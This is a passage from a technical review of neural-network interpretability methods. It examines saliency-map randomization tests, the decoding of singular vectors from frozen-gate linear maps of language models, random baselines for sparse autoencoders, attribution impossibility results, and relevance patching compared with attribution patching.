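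Multiplying a rank-one matrix by any vector gives a multiple of the same fixed vector. The later layers, including the one that separates "cat" from "dog", can then change only the size or sign of the relevance, and software rescales the map before displaying it anyway. The ordinary gradient is also a product of matrices, but their entries have mixed signs, so the columns of the product need not converge to one direction. Sixt and colleagues did not find this convergence in gradient times input.

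To measure the effect, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors and passed both back to the input. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, almost all the modified methods brought the two vectors to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. DeepLIFT was the exception, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed this interaction, its vectors converged too.

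In their clearest example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP maps meant to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical for the same trained VGG-16. This comparison does not use a randomized network, so it avoids most objections to the randomization tests. The theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, because setting negative signals to zero makes the backward pass nonlinear.

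### Whether the task decides the result

On MNIST, correct saliency maps for a trained network and a random one may be similar. The digit is the only object in the image, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a random network has little else to respond to. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the original tests mistook this effect of the task for a defect of the methods. ImageNet may have the same problem, since its photographs often show one centred object.

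They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete. In another, they pasted a second shape beside the digit and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name only the object from a chosen group. On these tasks, the guided maps for trained and random networks differed clearly. When there were two objects, the trained networks' maps also highlighted the correct one.

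These results show that a method can fail on one task without being insensitive in general, a conclusion that *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also draws. They don't show that guided backpropagation depends on the final layers, because training on a new task can also change the early layers, which Nie and colleagues had found do affect the guided map. A method could therefore pass on the espresso task and still give nearly the same map for every class.

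### Whether similarity scores can rank methods

Some researchers went beyond pass and fail and ranked methods by how much their maps changed. Binder and colleagues object that this rewards noise. Leaving out small constants, the SSIM of two patches A and B contains the factor

2·cov(A, B) / (var(A) + var(B))

where cov is the covariance and var the variance. Two independent noise patterns have a covariance near zero, so they get nearly the best possible score on a test that looks for dissimilar maps. A method that returned new random numbers each time would do extremely well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

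Randomizing from the top down also leaves much of the network's processing in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the weights above them are, so a faithful map should not highlight the grass before or after randomization. Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, preserve even more of the processing. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores.

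Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a unit with random weights, and one group's activations are ten times as large as the other's. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution is larger only about 3% of the time. Some similarity between the maps is therefore correct, and a method can produce less similar maps by being less accurate.

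Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They blurred the regions that each map rated highest and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, roughly the reverse of the randomization ranking. But a map that only finds edges might do well on this test, because blurring edges removes information that any classifier needs. Several members of the team also helped invent LRP, so they were defending their own method. The team acknowledges that occlusion tests are imperfect, and recommends using randomization only to check whether a map changes at all.

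Their argument does little to defend the LRP rule against the cat-and-dog example. Both of those maps came from the same trained network, so incomplete randomization cannot explain their similarity.

Two changes to the weight test might reduce the influence of noise. The first averages each map over several noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. The second replaces the similarity score with a measure of whether the map becomes more complex after the entire network is randomized. A method that always returns noise would not benefit from the second change, because its maps are already as complex as they can be. Despite these criticisms of the original tests, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still lists failing them as a typical weakness of methods that modify backpropagation.

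### Maps for text

Most of this evidence concerns images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the weight-randomization test on a BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The integrated gradients maps changed as soon as they randomized the top layer, even with the multiplication by the input. The median cosine similarity between the old and new maps was close to zero.

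They attribute the difference to how maps are made for text. A pixel's score appears directly on the map, but a token has hundreds of embedding entries, and researchers add their scores to get one number per token, so positive and negative scores cancel. Embedding entries also lack an image's visible structure, so multiplying by them doesn't produce a recognizable picture.

The contrast with images is weaker than it first appears because the main comparison used cosine similarity for text and SSIM for images. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the image maps by rank correlation, the correlations also fell close to zero after the first randomization. The finding also covers only one text classifier and applies to scores already summed for each token. A map that keeps every embedding entry, or a whole matrix per token, would not benefit from the same cancellation.

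### What passing establishes

None of these critics disputes that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model. A method that gives the same map regardless of what the later layers contain cannot explain what those layers do, although its maps may be useful for other purposes. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a map that depends only on the architecture can be informative about it.

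A saliency map can depend on the model without explaining anything. For example, if a network's weights seeded a random number generator that coloured the pixels, any change to the weights would change the map completely, and the map would pass the original tests. Reversing a good map's ranking, so that the least important pixels come first, would produce a map that is exactly as sensitive to the weights as the good one but ranks nearly every pixel incorrectly.

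Methods in use can also pass randomization tests and still do badly on other tests. Sixt and colleagues cite an experiment by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the pixels that each method rated most important, retrained the network from scratch on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Integrated gradients, which depends on the later layers, did as badly as guided backpropagation, which largely ignores them, and both did worse than choosing pixels at random.

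## What the randomization tests ask of frozen maps

A frozen map passes the weight-randomization test from the saliency literature almost by construction. Every weight matrix either is a factor in the map or helps set the gates, so randomizing any of them changes the map.

Randomization does not change exactness, because untrained models also have exact frozen maps. Any difference between a trained model and a random one must come from how researchers interpret the numbers, so the tests should examine those interpretations.

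### What Golden reads from the matrices

Most of Golden's readings use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term maps one input direction, the right singular vector v, to one output direction, the left singular vector u. The singular value σ is the gain. The terms are ordered from largest gain to smallest, and the v's are perpendicular to each other, as are the u's.

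In these symbols, the stable rank is (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁², so singular values of 10 and 1 give 101/100 = 1.01.

Golden decodes the right singular vectors with the embedding table and the left ones with the unembedding, both for the full map and for the map from the embeddings to each layer's output. For "The bridge out of Marin is the" in Qwen 3 14B, layers 20 to 22 yield mostly fragments and stray words such as "REGARD" and "massage". By layer 25 the leading vectors decode to "largest", "longest" and "gateway", and by layer 33 the predicted word, "only", comes first. The second singular vectors at that layer add "coast", "route" and "span".

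His other readings come from 100 short phrases. One is the average stable rank of the first token's matrix, which is close to 1 in both Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. He also sorted the phrases by the words that their vectors gave:

| What the decoded words have in common | Phrases |
|---|---|
| Both models' leading vectors give similar, common next words | 21 |
| Llama's later vectors are more abstract than Qwen's | 14 |
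| Qwen's later vectors contain related words in other languages | 38 |
| One of Qwen's later vectors consists mainly of word fragments such as "ing" and "ness" | 33 |

Golden concludes that language models work in extremely low-dimensional subspaces and that the singular vectors reveal the concepts the models use. The evidence for each conclusion has at least one other possible explanation.

### Words that the vocabulary could supply

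Every vector has a nearest token, so decoding always returns a list of words. Related tokens also lie close together in the embedding table. A list such as "bridge, bridges, Bridge, Bridges" therefore shows only that one vector points roughly towards "bridge", and its four words count as one piece of evidence.

The same clustering could produce the multilingual lists. For "The fresh bread smelled", one of Qwen's vectors decodes to "smell", "smells" and several Chinese words for smelling and fragrance. Golden takes such lists as evidence that the model draws on concepts shared between languages. But if Qwen's unembedding places those Chinese tokens near "smell", any vector pointing towards "smell" would decode to them too, regardless of what the layers computed. Decoding the unembedding's own vector for "smell" would show how much of the list comes from the unembedding.

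The word fragments raise a similar doubt. The fragment "e" comes first in the lists for "While walking", "To begin" and "The deep water", and "ection" and "eer" each appear in two of them. Golden suggests that Qwen is building words from parts, but a direction that recurs across such different phrases might instead be a fixed feature of the unembedding or the last layers.

The most direct control keeps the trained embedding and unembedding tables and replaces all the weights between them with random numbers. If "bridge" and "highway" still appear, the tables and the architecture are enough to produce them. A second control keeps the trained layers but shuffles the embedding table, so that "bridge" enters the model with another token's vector. If the right singular vectors, decoded with the shuffled table, still match the input tokens, they just reproduce the input and don't show that the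 model recognized it.

Neither control tests the choice of what to freeze. In SwiGLU, one could instead freeze the other branch and decode the resulting map, which is equally exact. Words that appear in both maps would be better evidence about the model than words that appear in only one. The rank-one matrix that exists for any function already decodes to a prompt word and the predicted word, so a reading has to provide more than those two words, as "coast" and "route" may do.

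### Why the words appear late

Training makes the last layer's output readable through the unembedding, but nothing requires this of the early layers. The logit lens, which passes a model's intermediate activations directly through the unembedding, also tends to give sensible words only in later layers.

The frozen map can inherit this pattern. When a token's matrix is close to rank one and its embedding has a reasonably large component along the leading right singular vector, the token's contribution to a layer's output points almost exactly along the leading left singular vector. Decoding that vector gives nearly the same words as decoding the contribution. Randomizing the weights would probably remove the pattern, but that would only confirm that the pattern comes from training. To show that the matrix adds information, one would have to compare the words decoded from it with those from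 the logit lens at the same layer.

### How the examples were chosen and sorted

The main table for Qwen 3 14B covers nine layers, three singular vectors and three input tokens, with up to eight decoded tokens for each combination. That makes up to 648 tokens, and a reader who knows the prompt can find connections among them afterwards. One late list contains "Kuwait", "Nile", "Edmonton", "Saskatchewan" and "Tulsa", which Golden describes as locations with notable bridges, but that description fits most large cities and rivers.

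The sorting of phrases has the same weakness. Golden doesn't say who did it and doesn't compare the counts with a baseline. Eight phrases also appear in both the first and second categories. Some of the contrasts are slight. For "To complete", he classes Llama's "projects" and "tasks" as abstract and Qwen's "orders" and "assignment" as concrete.

A blind test would settle most of this. Raters could see a decoded list and ten prompts, and pick the prompt that produced the list. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. To compare the models, raters could judge which of two lists is more abstract, with the model names removed. In some pairs, the two lists would come from different phrases. If raters choose Llama's list just as often in these mismatched pairs, the difference may be real, but it reflects the models or their vocabularies in general, not how they process a given phrase.

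### Why the first token has a rank near one

Random weights alone would probably not produce a stable rank near 1. A square matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean zero has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width, or about 768 for Llama 3.2 3B. The product of 28 such matrices has a stable rank of about 40. This estimate leaves out the gates and residual connections, but it suggests that the low rank would pass a randomization test.

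The low rank of a frozen map could pass a randomization test even if it were unrelated to predicting the next word. In many trained language models, the first token has far larger activations than any other token. Suppose this happens because one gate in an early MLP is enormous. The MLP's frozen matrix is then nearly rank one, because it is almost entirely the product of one column of weights and one row. The next normalization divides the first token's stream by its new, very large size, which shrinks everything else in the stream.

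Two details in Golden's results fit this explanation. The first token's matrix has the largest singular values, which he attributes to position information mixed with meaning. He is also surprised that the matrix for the beginning-of-text marker, which Llama 3.2 3B puts before every phrase, has a lower rank than the matrix for the first real word. The marker has no content to process, so the simplicity of the phrase does not easily explain its low rank.

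The marker also makes the 100 phrases less independent than they seem. Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activations at the marker are identical for all 100 phrases, and only the paths from the marker to the last position differ.

Putting the same phrase after an unrelated sentence would separate the two explanations. If "The" loses its low rank when it is no longer first, and the new first token acquires it, the cause is position. A simpler check is to leave out first tokens. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* when they measure the geometry of activations, discarding the first few tokens of each document and any others with exceptionally large activations. In the eight trained models they studied, the remaining tokens of a document typically varied along about 117 effective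 directions in the later layers. This differs from the rank of a single matrix, because the leading direction can change from one matrix to the next. But it shows why a rank near 1 for one token doesn't mean the model as a whole works in one or two dimensions.

A low stable rank also does not guarantee that one pair of singular vectors reproduces the output. For example, the matrix with singular values of 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01. If an input has a component of 0.05 along v₁ and 0.9 along v₂, the first pair contributes 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the output, while the second contributes more, 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Testing Golden's claim that a few singular vectors can approximate the computation therefore requires measuring the error that remains when only those vectors reconstruct the output.

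A rank near one would also make the input-side words insensitive to the later layers, a problem familiar from saliency maps. For a one-token input, suppose the map up to some middle layer is almost σuvᵀ. The later layers then multiply u but leave v nearly unchanged, so randomizing them would change the full matrix and its output-side words while the input-side words stayed the same. One could test this by randomizing the layers from the top down and decoding both sides at each step.

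No published study appears to have run any of these controls on frozen maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing any finding about a trained network with the same analysis of randomized ones. It notes that 20 randomized networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21. At ten seconds per map, computing maps for 100 phrases in each of 20 randomized versions of Llama 3.2 3B would take only about five and a half hours on one graphics card.

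### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran similar controls on sparse autoencoders, the separately trained networks that Golden intends his method to complement. They trained the autoencoders on activations from Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from versions of these models with random weights. In one version, each weight matrix had the mean and variance of the trained one but new random entries. Another version kept the trained embedding and unembedding tables and randomized the rest, which is the control needed for the decoded singular vectors.

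A language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to identify where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only when each occurrence of a token was given a new random vector in place of its embedding. An interpretable feature can therefore come from the text and the embeddings, without any learned computation in the layers.

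Heap and colleagues did find that the trained and random models differed in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models this spread increased with depth, while in the random ones most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This suggests that, for frozen maps, testing how the decoded words change from layer to layer may be more informative than testing whether they are legible.

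*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized the autoencoder and left the language model, Gemma 2 2B, unchanged. Its best-performing baseline started with random feature directions and let each turn by no more than about 37 degrees during training. This baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts by changing features, while an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.90 and 0.72.

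These near-ties make random features look better than they are, because training can improve a direction a good deal by turning it 37 degrees. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, one type of autoencoder explained 58% of the activations' variance, down from 85%, and another type's editing scores fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6. The stronger result comes from artificial data with 3,200 known features, where three of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. If a reconstruction this good can miss most of the true features, then a perfect one that requires no training is no safer a guide to them.

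Artificial data of this kind would also suit tests of frozen maps. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a test for the ordinary Jacobian that uses sequences generated by a process with known hidden states. The test computes the Jacobian at about 19,000 tokens that reveal a hidden state, adds up the effects on the next 64 positions, and compares the singular vectors with the model's representations of those states. Repeating this comparison with frozen maps would check them against known hidden states instead of relying on a reader's judgement about words.

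Song and colleagues made 156 untrained networks by replacing the weights of trained models with random numbers of various sizes. With small weights, the tokens of a document mostly varied along only a few directions, while with large weights the activations mostly resembled noise. The stable rank of a frozen map could also depend on the size of the random weights, so a fair control would use several sizes, or match the trained weights as Heap and colleagues did.

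### Weights that cancel noise

A reading that passes all these controls can still mislead, for a reason unrelated to transformers. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) describes the problem for linear models that decode brain recordings, where a large weight on a sensor need not mean that the sensor picks up the signal.

Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, x₁ = s + d, and a second records only the noise, x₂ = d. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, so the weights are (1, −1). With a signal of 3 and noise of 5, the sensors read 8 and 5, and the model returns 8 − 5 = 3. An attribution based on the weights assigns 8 to the first sensor and −5 to the second, although the second contains no information about the signal.

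The weights also change with the noise. If the second sensor picks up the noise at twice the strength, the best weights become (1, −0.5), though the signal still reaches only the first sensor. Kindermans and colleagues used a similar two-variable example in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) to show that gradients and guided backpropagation can mislead even when the model is linear.

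Each row of a frozen map is a set of weights like these, and the right singular vectors are combinations of the rows. Golden interprets these vectors as the input features that drive the computation. But token embeddings may share components that are irrelevant to a prediction, and a trained model may need weights that cancel them. This cancellation could explain why some decoded words have no clear relation to the prompt, in which case those words would be a poor guide to what the model uses.

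To fix this, Haufe and colleagues measure each input's covariance with the output. In the example, if the signal and the noise are independent, the second sensor has zero covariance with the output, so the result is (1, 0) up to a scale factor. Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks with PatternAttribution, but Sixt and colleagues found that its maps barely depended on the later layers.

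Computing a covariance requires many inputs, but each frozen map is exact for only one. One could compute it from the whole embedding table, but most of those embeddings would change the gates and so require a different map.

Even when weights are misleading about where the information is, they correctly describe what happens when one input changes on its own. With the weights (1, −1), adding 1 to the second sensor's reading and leaving the first alone lowers the model's output by exactly 1. A frozen map's weights are useful in this way only to the extent that the gates stay close to their frozen values when the input changes.

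## How far from its input the frozen map holds

Changing an input usually changes the gates, and a frozen map contains no information about how they change. Whether this disqualifies the map as an explanation depends on what an explanation has to do. Woodward (1997), a philosopher of science, argues that an explanation must show how the outcome would have changed under other conditions, as well as why it was to be expected.

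One of his examples derives the strength of an electric field. Near a long charged wire, the strength is inversely proportional to the distance, so a field of 5 units at 2 metres would be 2.5 units at 4 metres. Multiplying the distance by 2.5 also gives exactly 5 units at 2 metres, but it gives 10 units at 4 metres. The coefficient reproduces the field at 2 metres without showing what the field depends on.

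Golden uses the frozen maps to describe how a model's layers build up a prediction, which is a claim about causes inside the model. A defender could call the frozen map a mathematical explanation instead, but that would not support the causal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that accounts like Woodward's can allow for non-causal explanations.

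If we force the model to reuse its gates, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, the frozen map exactly predicts the effect of any change to the input, however large. But editing a prompt and running the model normally changes the gates too, so this guarantee no longer applies.

### Scores that add up without predicting

Adding up to the right output doesn't make a set of scores good at answering what-if questions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for attribution methods with two properties:

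- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs. If the baseline is an input of zero and the output there is zero, this is the same as conservation.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

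Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can take any value in an interval around its current one, and that the baseline puts some weight outside the immediate neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside this neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues note that reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

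Suppose a user sees only the scores and must decide between two possible behaviours, such as the output rising or falling as a feature increases. Under these assumptions, no decision rule is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same scores.

A feature can have the same score in two models whose outputs move in opposite directions when it increases. Suppose a single feature x has a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. One model returns x unchanged, and the other returns 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature's score is 1 in both cases. But increasing the feature to 1.1 raises the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.9. The gradient at the input distinguishes the two models, since it is 1 for the first and −1 for the second.

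Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and checked whether the scores could be used to predict which way the output would change and whether it was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

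The theorem doesn't apply directly to frozen maps, because they need not be linear in the required sense. For example, a network could compute x₁ as x₁ + x₂x₁ − x₁x₂, with the first factor of each product as the gate. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the frozen map assigns 2 + 6 = 8 to x₁ and −6 to x₂. These scores sum to the correct output, 2, but x₂ has no effect on the output, so linearity would require its score to be zero.

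In a ReLU network without biases, the frozen map satisfies completeness (its scores add up to the output), and its coefficients still correctly predict the effect of small changes because the map is the gradient. The theorem doesn't apply to these networks because doubling their input must double their output, which rules out most of the models used in the proof. In a transformer, the frozen map differs from the gradient, so it can mispredict the effect of even the smallest changes.

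### The size of the error

If the input changes from x to x + δ, the frozen map's error is the part of the output change that comes from the gates. With M(x) again standing for the frozen map at x, this is

[M(x + δ) − M(x)](x + δ)

For a small input change δ, the gates change roughly in proportion to δ. If M′(x; δ) is the resulting first-order change in the map, the error is approximately M′(x; δ)x, so halving δ roughly halves the error.

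The tangent is the prediction from the ordinary Jacobian J(x), which is f(x) + J(x)δ. Since the output is the product of M(x) and x, the product rule gives

J(x)δ = M(x)δ + M′(x; δ)x

The first term on the right is the change the frozen map predicts, and the second is the map's first-order error. The tangent includes both terms, so its error is second-order, and halving the change in the input cuts that error to about a quarter.

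For Swish at x = 2, the ordinary derivative exceeds the frozen slope by 0.210, which is x times the sigmoid's derivative (2 × 0.105). When the input rises by 0.1, the frozen map's error is 0.021 and the tangent's is 0.0002. When it rises by 0.05, the errors are 0.011 and 0.00006.

### A chord instead of a tangent

For larger changes in the input, the frozen map can be more accurate than the tangent. The table shows what each one, taken at x = 2, predicts for Swish at other inputs.

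| New input | True output | Frozen map | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.928 | 3.523 | 3.943 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.671 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 |

The frozen map is a straight line that meets the Swish curve at the origin and at x = 2. It is therefore exact when the input is zero, where the tangent at x = 2 predicts a negative output. The frozen map is closer than the tangent for inputs below about 0.63, and the tangent is closer above that, except at 2, where both are exact. Neither is useful at −2, because Swish flattens out there while both lines keep falling.

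This gives the frozen map an advantage for questions about removing a signal altogether, but the advantage is guaranteed only when everything the gates depend on goes to zero together. In the SwiGLU unit with inputs 2 and 3, removing the second input makes the output zero, as Golden's row predicts. Removing the first input instead also makes the output zero, but the row still predicts 5.285.

Normalization causes the same problem. Setting the second entry of (3, 4) to zero lowers the root mean square from 3.536 to 2.121. The first entry of RMSNorm's output therefore rises from 0.849 to 1.414, but the frozen map still predicts 0.849.

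Normalization may be less of a problem for small changes in random directions. A small change perpendicular to the vector leaves its length the same to first order, so the frozen denominator remains correct. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, with a typical cosine of about 0.018. Changes along the vector are the worst case. If the vector doubles in length, the frozen map's output also doubles, while the real output stays the same.

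### Regions where the map stays exact

In a ReLU network, M′ is zero within each linear region, so the frozen map stays exact until some unit's input crosses zero. How useful this is depends on the size of the regions.

In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) showed how to measure the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. If z is the input to a unit's ReLU and g is the length of z's gradient with respect to the network's input, the unit's boundary is |z|/g away. For example, a unit with z = 0.3 and g = 5 would switch off if the network's input moved 0.06 straight toward the boundary. The smallest such distance over all units is the radius of a ball around the input in which the whole network is linear.

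They measured this radius for the 10,000 test images of MNIST in a four-layer network. They then trained two versions with a penalty meant to enlarge the regions by pushing their boundaries away from the training images. The penalty is the squared length of the gradient of each unit's input, plus an extra amount if that input is within 1 of zero.

| Training | Accuracy | Median distance to a boundary | Median change in one pixel that can cross a boundary | Regions containing test images |
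|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0053 | 10,000 |
| With penalty | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.0530 | 9,986 |
| With stronger penalty | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.1593 | 8,523 |

After ordinary training, every test image was in its own region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in a standard 8-bit image is 0.0039, and changing the most sensitive pixel by two steps was enough to move a typical image out of its region. The penalty made the regions many times larger with little or no loss of accuracy. With the stronger penalty, some regions contained images of different but similar-looking digits, such as 1 and 7.

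Leaving a region causes less error than these distances suggest. The unit that switches at the boundary outputs zero there, so the network's output doesn't jump. If a ReLU's input falls from 0.1 to −0.1, for instance, the frozen map gives its output as −0.1 instead of 0. The error grows gradually as the input moves further and more units switch.

The penalty also had less effect on larger networks. Exact distances took too much computation for an 18-layer network trained on photographs of 256 kinds of object, so Lee and colleagues instead compared the gradient at each photograph with the gradient at random points nearby. The penalty reduced the median difference by only about 6%.

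None of this applies directly to the language models that Golden studied, because the method requires a piecewise linear network and these models are only pointwise linear. Training for larger regions also produces a different model, so it doesn't make an existing one easier to explain.

### How the map changes between images

The frozen map of a bias-free ReLU network stays exact when the input image is multiplied by any positive number. This scaling multiplies every unit's input by the same number, so no unit crosses zero and no gate changes. A map frozen for a noisy photograph therefore still gives the network's exact output when every pixel value, noise included, is doubled. Mohan and colleagues' denoisers have this property, and *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) builds on it in a more modern architecture.

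Other changes to an image do change the map, but systematically. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) analyses denoisers of the kind used in image generators. Each denoiser in effect describes the noisy image as a sum of wave-like patterns that depend on the shapes in the image, and shrinks the contributions that are mostly noise. The paper attributes the waves to the convolutions and concludes that the adaptation to shapes must come from the ReLUs, which are the network's gates.

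In one experiment, the training images showed disks of varying position, size and brightness. A map frozen for a disk on the left would probably filter an image of a disk on the right poorly, because its patterns would follow the wrong outline. But each image's map has patterns that follow its own disk's outline, so we can predict roughly how the map will change if the disk moves. This rule answers the sort of question Woodward thinks an explanation should answer, although no single frozen map does. Golden does not offer a comparable rule for how a language model's map changes with the prompt.

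Another approach gives up exactness for a map that changes less as the input changes. In a ReLU network, a unit's gate is 1 when its input is 0.01 and 0 when its input is −0.01. *Tapping into the Black Box* (Satkiewicz, 2025) replaces these gates with softer ones when computing the gradient. A sigmoid, for example, would give gates of 0.5025 and 0.4975.

The resulting matrix no longer reproduces the output, but it is less sensitive to small differences between neighbouring regions. For three standard ImageNet classifiers, Satkiewicz found that these modified gradients showed recognizable features of the class. He suggests that they approximate a simpler linear model the network has learned. His evidence is largely visual, though, and guided backpropagation also produced convincing pictures that barely depended on the later layers. Predicting the outputs for altered images would be a stronger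 test.

### Whether tokens make the distance irrelevant

Golden writes that his map "will be extremely different" a short distance away in embedding space, but he doesn't report the distance or the size of the difference. For a small enough step, the difference has to be small, because every gate in these models changes continuously. A Swish gate, for example, changes by only about 1% between inputs of 2 and 2.1.

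Small changes can add up over many layers. If each of the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B made its factor in the product 1% larger, the product would grow by 32%. If these 1% changes instead went in random directions, they would mostly cancel, leaving a difference of around 5%. We would have to measure a trained model to know which case is closer.

Golden also argues that the neighbourhood around an input matters less for language models than for other networks, because a language model only receives the embeddings of tokens, not the points between them. He sees no obvious need to explore embeddings that don't represent any word.

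This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the frozen map is wrong about tiny changes. No user can change the embedding of "bridge" by 1%, so the tangent's greater accuracy for such changes has little practical value for questions about prompts. But the answer doesn't address replacing one token with another, which is the smallest change a user can make to a prompt without altering its length.

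Replacing one token with another usually changes the embedding by a large amount. If the two embeddings have the same length and are perpendicular, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length. Even with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the distance is 0.63 times the length. The approximation for small δ therefore no longer applies. The chord is also exact at zero, but that doesn't help because the new token's embedding isn't zero.

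Suppose a Swish unit receives an input of 2 from the token "bridge", and replacing "bridge" with "tunnel" changes that input to −1. The unit's true output is then −0.269. The frozen map predicts −0.881 and the tangent predicts −1.511. The frozen map is closer, but its error is still more than twice the size of the true output.

The frozen map may accurately predict the effect of replacing a token if the token mainly supplies content that attention copies and its replacement receives the same attention. The map can miss the effect completely if the token mainly determines which positions the model attends to, as the name in the bank-balance question does.

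Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorem for continuous inputs, but add that the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

Recomputing the map for every new prompt would make it exact each time. But this requires running the model on that prompt, which already produces the new output, so the new map describes a result we already have. Collecting a map for every prompt in advance isn't possible, since a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, like Llama 3's, allows more than 10³⁵ different seven-token prompts.

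Running the model is also a strong alternative to any method of predicting its output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend it as a reliable but compute-intensive way to answer what-if questions. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether small changes in ten features affect the output. For a single token replacement, one run gives the exact answer and takes much less time than computing a frozen map.

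A frozen map would be more useful for screening many replacements at once. A prompt of seven tokens has about 900,000 possible single-token replacements, and one set of matrices gives a prediction for all of them. The predictions would only have to rank the replacements well enough to show which ones are worth running through the model.

Golden's argument about tokens is even weaker inside the model, because only the embeddings come from a fixed list. After the first layer, the residual stream can take a far wider range of values, and researchers often change it directly, for example by adding a small vector or copying in an activation from another prompt. A frozen map that starts at an intermediate layer has to hold for both small and large changes of this kind.

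## How well frozen maps predict interventions and other inputs

The best evidence that frozen gates have predictive value comes from experiments that change a model's activations rather than its prompt. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures the actual change in output. Each component needs its own run. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, so patching every MLP output for a 15-token prompt takes 540 runs, one for each layer and position.

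Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

Here a is the component's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the other prompt, and g is the gradient of the output score with respect to that activation, evaluated at a. Computing the activations takes two forward passes, and computing all the gradients takes one backward pass. The estimate is a linear approximation around a, so it can be badly wrong when a′ is far from a.

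Relevance patching (RelP) keeps this formula but computes g differently. Jafari and colleagues hold the normalization denominators and activation multipliers constant during the backward pass, as Golden does. The estimate therefore comes from a partly frozen map from the component to the output score. RelP needs no more computation than attribution patching.

### The test against real patches

Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model must identify who receives something. For example, the next word after "Tom and Lucy went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" should be "Lucy". In the paired prompt, the two names swap roles and the other words stay the same. The team built 100 such pairs from three sentence templates and used the difference between the two names' scores as the output.

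They then compared each estimate with the true effects of activation patching in eight models. The table gives the Pearson correlations, where 1 means the estimates are perfectly proportional to the true effects. Attribution patching is labeled "Gradient" in the table.

| Model | MLP outputs: gradient | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: gradient | Attention outputs: RelP | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP |
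|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
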